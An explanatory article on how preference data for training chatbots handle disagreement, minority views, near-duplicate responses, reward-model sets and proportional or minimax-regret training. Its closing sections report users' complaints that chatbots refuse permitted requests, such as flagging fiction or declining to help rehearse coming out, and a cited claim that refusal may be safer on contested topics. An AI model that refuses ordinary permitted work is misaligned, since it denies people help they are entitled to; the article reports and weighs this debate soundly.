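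The instructions asked annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. Annotators completed ten practice tasks, and some tasks contained only one relevant response, to check that annotators were paying attention. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. These checks catch careless answers but do not test whether people would make the same choice again.

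The annotators were less representative than the survey respondents. They all needed some English to read the instructions, and they were more educated than the researchers had intended. Many people over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not also balance it by education.

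### Do deliberately varied answers exaggerate disagreement?

People disagree more visibly about responses that are further apart, even if their tastes stay the same. Suppose half of the annotators have a taste of +1 for traditional values and the other half −1. If two responses differ by 0.2 units in how traditional they are, each annotator chooses the one she prefers 55% of the time. If they differ by 2 units, she does so 88% of the time. Lasting disagreement, by the measure that Saravanan and colleagues use, rises from 0.01 to 0.58.

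A model that accounts for the distance between responses would recover the same tastes from both pairs, but a developer who looked only at how people's choices split would think the second population was far more polarised. Both measurements can be useful, since the closer pair shows how much people would disagree about the answers a chatbot currently gives, and the more distant pair shows how much they might gain from answers it doesn't give.

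Many people in the survey seem to have been content with an ordinary response. Americans chose the default answer more than half the time, even though one of the three other responses usually expressed similar values. If people cared only about values, those two responses would have split their supporters, like the red and blue buses. The default may simply have been better written, since the researchers did not ask the model to give it a particular outlook.

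Including the default choices moved people's scores towards self-expression. But many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and scores remained evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values. Leaving out the default choices therefore does not fully explain the disagreement.

The survey could also have understated disagreement. Its choice sets on these dimensions always included a balanced response, and some people might have chosen it because it was in the middle, which is known as the compromise effect. People with unusual tastes might not have found a suitable response. In an earlier exploratory study with about 200 people per country, participants could describe a different response if none of those offered suited them. The researchers used these answers to choose the two dimensions for the main survey, which did not include this option.

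Asking a model for "diverse values" also means that the model determines which differences appear in the answers. It might write a patronising caricature of a religious answer, which religious people would reject, and the data would then make them look more secular than they are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may have judged the responses on something other than the values they were meant to express, and that their evidence for negatively correlated sampling is limited to two dimensions.

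*CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models match the preferences of different communities, also builds contrast into its choice sets. It uses Reddit comments, removes near-duplicates, and rejects any comment whose similarity to another in the set is 0.8 or more. Each set must also span several levels of popularity and emotional tone. This makes the options easier to tell apart, but an unpopular comment can appear as prominently as a popular one, so the mix of options does not show how common each view is in the community.

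### When near-duplicates change the scores

Near-duplicates can also change which response ranks first. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define approximate clones as responses that are very close by some measure of distance and that every annotator values almost equally. Two texts that differ by one synonym would usually be approximate clones. Adding a clone provides almost no new information about people's preferences, so ideally it would barely change the scores. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit does not guarantee this, even when the new response is an exact copy.

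Their counterexample can be illustrated with a chatbot that describes Paris by its romance, its art or its food. Among the annotators, 40% rank these romance, art, food; 30% rank them food, romance, art; and 30% rank them art, food, romance. Each annotator gives her favourite a weight of 100, her second choice 10 and her last choice 1, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developer then adds a second, identical description of the food.

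| Description | Average share of wins before | Average share of wins after |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.545 | 0.514 |
| Art | 0.500 | 0.546 |
| Food | 0.455 | 0.470 for each copy |

Adding a copy of the food answer moves art above romance, although nobody's tastes have changed. Art beats food 64% of the time, while romance beats it only 45% of the time, so the copy raises art's Borda score (its average win rate against the other answers) relative to romance's. Since a balanced Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, the reward model's ranking changes too.

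Training can magnify the small gaps between the fitted scores. If the original model writes about each topic equally often and β is again 0.1, the ideal trained chatbot would describe romance 72% of the time without the developer's added copy. With the copy, it would describe art 68% of the time and romance only 25%.

Copies have a different effect when people name only their favourite answer. If everyone answers truthfully, romance gets 40% of the votes, and art and food get 30% each. Copying food splits its votes and leaves romance in first place. Copying romance would leave each version with about 20%, behind both art and food, whereas in pairwise comparisons romance would stay first. A copy may therefore change the winner in one format but not in the other. Procaccia and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues had also studied duplicates, mainly in choices among three responses.

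### Giving near-duplicates less weight

A developer can merge exact copies before training, but it is harder to decide when two slightly different responses should count as one. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each response by how distinctive it is. They represent every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset.

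For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, with responses at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a response at (0.9,1), which nearly duplicates the one at (1,1), the weights of the first two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The weight of the response at (1,1) drops to 0.025 and its near-duplicate gets 0.395. Their total is 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the original had alone.

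Training then multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses. Apart from a term that keeps the scores from becoming too large, it minimises

$$-\sum_{x,y} w_x w_y\,P(x \text{ over } y)\,\log\frac{e^{r_x}}{e^{r_x}+e^{r_y}}$$

where $w_x$ is the weight of response $x$ and $r_x$ is its score. The fitted scores rank responses by a weighted average of their win rates. In the Paris example, if the two copies of the food description each count half as much as the others, the average for romance returns to 0.545 and the average for art returns to 0.500.

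Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. For any limit on how much the scores may change, adding a response close enough to an existing one keeps the change within that limit. The proof assumes that the recorded win rates match the population's and that people's scores change gradually across the space of responses.

They also tried the method on text. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators with the three sets of interests in the example. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons covered romance, art and food, and another of the same size also included descriptions of restaurants. With standard training, adding restaurants changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art, as in the calculation. With weighted training, the average score for each topic changed little.

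The study used no human annotators, and the researchers chose the topics to produce clear clones. They say that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such distinct categories, and that the study does not show how common the problem is. The theory also assumes many comparisons between every pair of responses, but in practice a response may appear in only one comparison. Grouping similar responses could help, but the result may then depend on how the developer groups them.

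Another difficulty is that the test measured distance using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and texts with similar embeddings can differ in ways that matter to people. A letter to a landlord might have nearly the same embedding as a copy that cites the wrong clause of the lease, although annotators would strongly prefer the correct one. The method would still use a comparison of the two, but would give it little weight if they had to share a small region.

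The weights also depend on which possible responses the developer includes in the space. An odd response can get a large weight because nothing else is near it, even if a chatbot would almost never write anything similar. Procaccia and colleagues tried both a very broad space and one limited to points near the observed responses, and in both, the weighted method's scores stayed stable when they added clones. They did not test whether people would agree with the resulting ranking.

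## What is given up to represent minority and plural views?

Varied responses give people with unusual tastes something to choose, but a dataset represents those people only if the developer surveys enough of them and keeps their answers. Doing this can require covering fewer prompts, knowing more about each annotator, training more models, or giving model responses that win fewer comparisons.

### More annotators or more prompts?

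Suppose 10% of people hold a view that leads them to prefer a different response from everyone else. Three randomly chosen annotators will include nobody with that view 73% of the time (0.9³), and ten will include nobody with it 35% of the time. With a budget of 30,000 labels, a developer could collect three labels on each of 10,000 prompts or ten on each of 3,000.

| Expected result | Three labels, 10,000 prompts | Ten labels, 3,000 prompts |
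|---|---|---|
| Labels from the minority | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Prompts with at least one minority label | 2,710 | 1,954 |
| Prompts with at least two | 280 | 792 |
| Prompts where the minority outvotes the rest | 280 | Fewer than 1 |

Using three labels per prompt instead of ten spreads the minority's answers over more prompts. Using ten makes it much more likely that a second person gives the same dissenting answer, which matters if the developer suspects that some of these answers are mistakes. Even ten labels give only a rough idea of how people divide on one prompt. Estimating a 10% share to within 5 points would take about 140 labels.

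If a model will pool answers across prompts, there is a theoretical argument for using more prompts rather than more annotators per prompt. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models trained to predict how annotators split. With few annotators per prompt, the recorded split differs from the true one by chance. For a 90–10 split, this adds 0.03 to the average squared error with three annotators and 0.009 with ten. The added error is the same whichever reward models the developer trains, so it doesn't change which ones are best on average. The paper's limit on how misleading the measured error can be depends on the number of prompts, and would be up to 1.8 times as wide with 3,000 prompts as with 10,000.

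A developer could also combine the two approaches. Suppose every prompt splits annotators 90–10 and the developer starts with three labels on each of 6,000 prompts. The three annotators will disagree on about 1,620 prompts, and collecting seven more labels on each of those would bring the total to just under 30,000 labels. The developer should estimate the split from only the seven later labels, because these prompts were selected for disagreement among the first three. This plan still misses the minority view on the other 4,380 or so prompts.

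A developer that can identify a minority in advance can recruit more of its members and give each of their answers less weight. This works for minorities defined by age or language, but not for those defined by a taste that nobody has recorded.

### Majority labels or recorded disagreement?

Hiring more annotators helps represent a minority view only if the developer keeps a record of how their votes split. If the developer keeps only the majority label, a view held by 10% of people appears less often with ten annotators than with three, as the table's last row shows.

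Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. A chatbot without safety training wrote the responses, so that some would be objectionable. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses.

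The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using DPO and five ways of handling disagreement. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

| What the training data kept | Average fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
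| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using majority ratings. Averaging the ratings did almost as well, so most of the benefit did not require keeping each person's rating separate. A lone objection can raise the average without changing the majority rating. For example, if two people rate a response 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 1, but the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2.

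The amount of data may explain part of these results. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per response. Raters disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of responses, so requiring full agreement leaves only around 260 responses. Comparing averages with majority ratings is fairer, since both give at most one rating per response. But a lower toxicity score does not show that the dissenters would prefer the trained model.

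Ali and colleagues also compared rating scales, and found that using the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a two-point version by 0.198. They made the shorter scales by merging categories in the original ratings, and left neutral ratings out of the two-point version. The experiment therefore measures the effect of discarding detail after people have answered, but doesn't show how people would answer if they saw only two options.

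### How much do groups differ?

People from different groups rated the same responses differently. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Percentages from the kind of regression they used normally describe the odds of a higher rating, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If half of women rated a response above some level of toxicity, 18% lower odds would mean that 45% of men did.

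These differences carried over to the trained models. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', with a similar gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings. The groups that had given lower marks for emotional awareness produced the higher-scoring models, perhaps because stricter raters approved only of the more sensitive responses. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard, so the results don't show which model conservative or Black users would prefer.

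In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people from different demographic groups compare chatbots, rankings varied most by age. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Ranks can change a lot when chatbots are nearly tied, so these numbers don't show how strongly the groups disagreed. People aged 55 and over also declared more ties than those aged 18 to 34 (12.5% compared with 9.7%), so dropping ties would discard slightly more of older people's answers.

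People within each group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group they trained on. Recruiting from many groups brings in more views, but an annotator's group doesn't predict her individual answers well.

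### Minority views, mistakes and views developers reject

Someone who disagrees with the majority may hold a minority view or may have clicked the wrong button. One answer per person can't distinguish the two, but asking each person about five related prompts could. If 10% of people hold the view, about 10% will dissent all five times. If everyone instead makes independent mistakes 10% of the time, only about one person in 100,000 will dissent that consistently.

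Annotators do repeat some mistakes. One who has misunderstood the instructions will look consistent. So will one who always picks the first response, unless the developer shuffles the order. Questions with an obvious answer can catch both mistakes. Asking annotators for their reasons is less reliable, as Wu's choice-blindness experiment suggests.

Developers may also have reasons not to train on a view that people hold sincerely. Suppose 10% of annotators sincerely prefer a response that says vaccines cause autism. A quality check for careless annotators shouldn't remove them. The reason to reject the response is that it is false, which would still apply if 60% preferred it. A developer could keep these annotators' choices in the dataset, leave them out of training, and publish the rule it used to exclude them. Outsiders could then check whether the rule excludes preferences for false or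 harmful responses, or merely unpopular preferences.

### Anonymous or linked answers?

To separate a minority view from a mistake in this way, the developer needs to know which answers came from the same person, and linked answers can reveal a lot about that person. In the earlier population divided between tastes of +2 and −2 for playfulness, if an annotator chooses a playful response over a neutral one three times in a row, there is a more than 99% chance that they like playfulness. Few people would mind a developer knowing this, but the same calculation could reveal their religion or politics.

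Developers can reduce the privacy risk of linking a person's answers by replacing names with random numbers, linking only a few answers, or publishing only the share of people who gave each answer. Each step limits what they or other researchers can learn. Ge and colleagues' theory requires only two linked answers per person, but finding types of annotator in practice may take many more. People might also answer sensitive questions less honestly if they know a developer is linking their answers.

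Recording demographic groups instead of individuals would not solve the problem, because people within a group disagree so much. A combination of age, ethnicity, politics and country might also identify someone.

### What people want but cannot say in a comparison

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's own descriptions of how a chatbot should behave, taken from the PRISM survey, which covered 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

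People who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted unpopular facts or facts they thought others would censor. They could therefore choose different responses in a comparison while all saying they wanted the truth. People also disagreed openly about whether a chatbot should seem human. Of the 229 who mentioned it, 131 were in favour, 76 were against and 22 had mixed views.

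Many requests came with conditions. One person wrote that a chatbot should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". If this person chose a plain response over a warm one, the choice would look the same as one made by someone who never wants warmth. A second comparison, in which the user has asked for a warm reply, could distinguish the two people. Comparisons can therefore capture some conditions, but only those the developer thinks to test.

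The survey question invited people to describe different behaviour in different situations, which probably made them more likely to include conditions. The descriptions averaged 40 words, so people who didn't mention politeness may still want it. Two researchers independently classified a tenth of the descriptions, and their agreement was moderate (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

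Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that chatbots' continued false statements suggest current methods fail to identify what people want. But developers may know that people want accuracy and still be unable to provide it.

### Sets of reward models

One way to keep several views is to replace the single reward model with a small set. Halpern and colleagues call a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that score one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The models can be weighted, so if 70% of annotators prefer a playful response to a formal one, models with 70% of the total weight should score the playful one higher. A single reward model that always follows the majority would put that share at 100%, which is 30 points too high.

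The set of models can be small even if the population is large. Twenty-five models that exactly reproduced the preferences of 25 randomly drawn annotators would typically match the population's split to within 10 points. Since nobody knows an annotator's complete preferences, Halpern and colleagues train the models one at a time, the first to predict the recorded splits and each later one to correct the remaining errors. They adjust the weights after each step.

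The tests used four datasets, one of which had automatic scores in place of human answers. Sets of two to four reward models predicted the splits on new prompts better than any single model that always picks a winner could. Sets larger than about six brought little further improvement. A model that always picks a winner is a fairly easy standard to beat, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities and can predict a 70–30 split. The advantage of a set is that a developer can train a chatbot on each reward model, and the chatbots will have different outlooks.

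A set of models that mirrors the population might include views that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove models that disagree with people unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. However, this test detects rare views whether or not they are harmful. If 10% of people disagreed with the other 90% about every pair, a model representing that minority would disagree with a randomly chosen annotator 90% of the time, and removing it would leave only the majority's view.

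### A chatbot that varies its answers in proportion

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single chatbot that gives each response at a rate close to the share of people who like it best. But pairwise data aren't enough to work out those shares. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but nobody in the first likes B best and nobody in the second likes A best.

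Pairwise data do set an upper limit. Anyone who likes A best must prefer it to every other response, so A's share of first choices cannot exceed its share in its worst comparison. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability in proportion to this limit:

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ over } j), \qquad \pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

The table applies the method to the earlier example of feedback on a poem.

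| Response | Share of first choices | Upper limit from pairs | How often the chatbot gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt criticism | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| B, warm encouragement | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| C, a mixture | 25% | 55% | 42% |

Ordinary training on these comparisons would have given C about 99% of the time. The proportional chatbot gives every response at least 77% as often as its share of first choices. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise data can guarantee more than $2/M$ of that share in every case, where $M$ is the number of responses. With 20 responses, that limit is 10%.

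A chatbot trained to represent preferences proportionally wins fewer comparisons. In a test based on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF beat a random choice of film 78% of the time, while the proportional method did so 60% of the time. But RLHF never recommended some people's favourites, whereas the proportional method recommended every film at a rate of at least 49% of its share of first choices. The trade-off was smaller in a test where GPT-4.1 supplied preferences about writing style. The proportional method beat the original model 84.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for DPO, and the lowest ratio of recommendation rate to share of first choices rose from 38% to 50%.

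### Protecting the group that loses most

Chidambaram and colleagues, who introduced EM-DPO, use it to find types of annotator and then train one chatbot to limit the harm to any of them. They measure a group's regret, which is how much worse off it is with the shared chatbot than with one trained for that group alone:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

Here $r_k$ is group $k$'s reward, $\pi$ is the shared chatbot and $\pi_k^*$ is the group's own chatbot. Using regret instead of reward prevents a group from dominating the result just because its reward is low under every chatbot.

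Suppose 70% of people have a taste of +2 for playfulness and 30% have −2. If the chatbot is always playful, the first group has no regret and the second has a regret of 4. If it is always neutral, both groups have a regret of 2. This is the lowest possible maximum, so the method chooses neutrality, and the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0. The method would make the same choice if only 1% disliked playfulness, although the average would then fall from 1.96 to 0. Because group size doesn't affect the choice, a type made up of careless annotators would get as much protection as a real minority.

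Chidambaram and colleagues start with equal weight on each type. They train the chatbot, measure each type's regret, give more weight to the types with the most regret, and repeat. On simulated survey answers from four countries, the highest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. On the simulated personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14.

Mexico, which made up 30% of the simulated people, had the highest regret of any group in the survey test. Britain, the smallest group at 15%, had a regret of only 0.78 under ordinary DPO. A group's size therefore does not reliably predict how badly a single model serves it.

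The 1.73 result depended on linked pairwise answers and not on a third option. The three methods for keeping several views need different things from the data:

| Method | What annotators must provide | What the developer can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-calibrated set | Comparisons with the split recorded, preferably from several people per pair | Names, groups and linked answers |
| Population-proportional chatbot | The split on every pair of responses, or a good estimate of it | Names, groups and linked answers |
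| Lowest maximum regret | Several linked answers per person, or one choice among three under stronger assumptions | Group labels |

If the developer asked each person to pick the best of all the responses, it would learn directly what share of people put each one first and wouldn't need Kim and colleagues' upper limits. A pairwise-calibrated set of reward models can also be wrong about first choices. In the example with two populations, a set built for the first would be perfectly calibrated for the second, yet no reward model in it would put B first. Halpern and colleagues say that fixing this would require rankings or best-of-several choices.

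### One model or several?

The poem example shows why a developer might choose a single compromise. Nobody ranks the mixed response last, while a proportional chatbot that doesn't know who is asking would give people their least favourite response 29% of the time. A single model can also learn from everyone's data, and the developer has only one model to test. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and polarisation, which is one reason they prefer a small set of models.

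However, a compromise may please nobody. In the poem example, 75% of people would get their second choice. If a second choice is worth 80% of a favourite and a last choice is worth nothing, the compromise is worth 85% of a favourite on average. To do better, a system that tries to give each person her favourite, and gives her last choice when it guesses wrong, would have to guess correctly more than 85% of the time. If a second choice is worth only 20% of a favourite, the system would have to guess correctly more than 40% of the time.

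Training one model to meet two standards can also weaken its performance on both. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity ratings alone, toxicity fell by 0.243. When they trained on emotional awareness as well, toxicity fell by only 0.159, and emotional awareness did not improve significantly more than with either kind of training alone.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared a single reward model with separate models for three groups of simulated people, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Separate models raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. This evidence is weak because there were only 60 simulated people and the single model did worse than guessing. The paper attributes the gap to a majority dominating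 minorities, but the three groups were the same size.

Human comparisons of existing chatbots provide better evidence. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard, grouped by the language of the prompt. They looked for the best mix of chatbots to assign to users at random. The best mix for all users together contained only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Optimising instead for the language group with the lowest win rate produced a mix of four chatbots, which raised the lowest group's win rate and modestly reduced the highest group's. They found a similar trade-off between ethnic groups in HUMAINE.

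A random mix is a crude way to serve different groups. When developers can tell the groups apart, as with language, they could give each group the chatbot it prefers. When they can't, users could choose for themselves, or the chatbot could present several answers. A single model could also follow instructions about tone, which would satisfy people who want it to sound human only when asked. But Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

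### Wider inclusion or uniform safety rules?

Including more people brings in more disagreement about safety rules. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 162 people who mentioned restrictions on what a chatbot will say. Of these, 106 wanted them, 38 opposed them and 18 had mixed views. Some critics called the restrictions censorship. Others objected to particular mistakes, such as a chatbot flagging their fiction or refusing to help someone rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

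A uniform rule is easier to test and protects people who don't know how to change the settings. But Ali and colleagues' results suggest that where the rule draws the line would depend partly on who rated the examples. The researchers argue that inclusion improves safety, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most, but they did not measure how often the models refused reasonable requests. Their results also don't show that the most inclusive data are always the safest. Training on women's ratings produced less toxic models than training on men's, so a developer who cared only about lowering toxicity might leave men out.

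Many people who criticised restrictions wanted to be able to override them after a warning. This is reasonable when the risk falls mainly on the person asking, as with offensive language in her own story. It is much harder to justify when the answer could help her hurt someone else, because that person has not agreed to the risk. Kirk and colleagues' proposal of "personalisation within bounds", which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss, would let people adjust a model within shared rules.

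Preference data can help a developer decide what people should be able to adjust, but they don't settle what the limits should be. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested topics, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reflecting the population's views. They add that refusing too often makes a chatbot less useful and that even a neutral answer can hide a bias.
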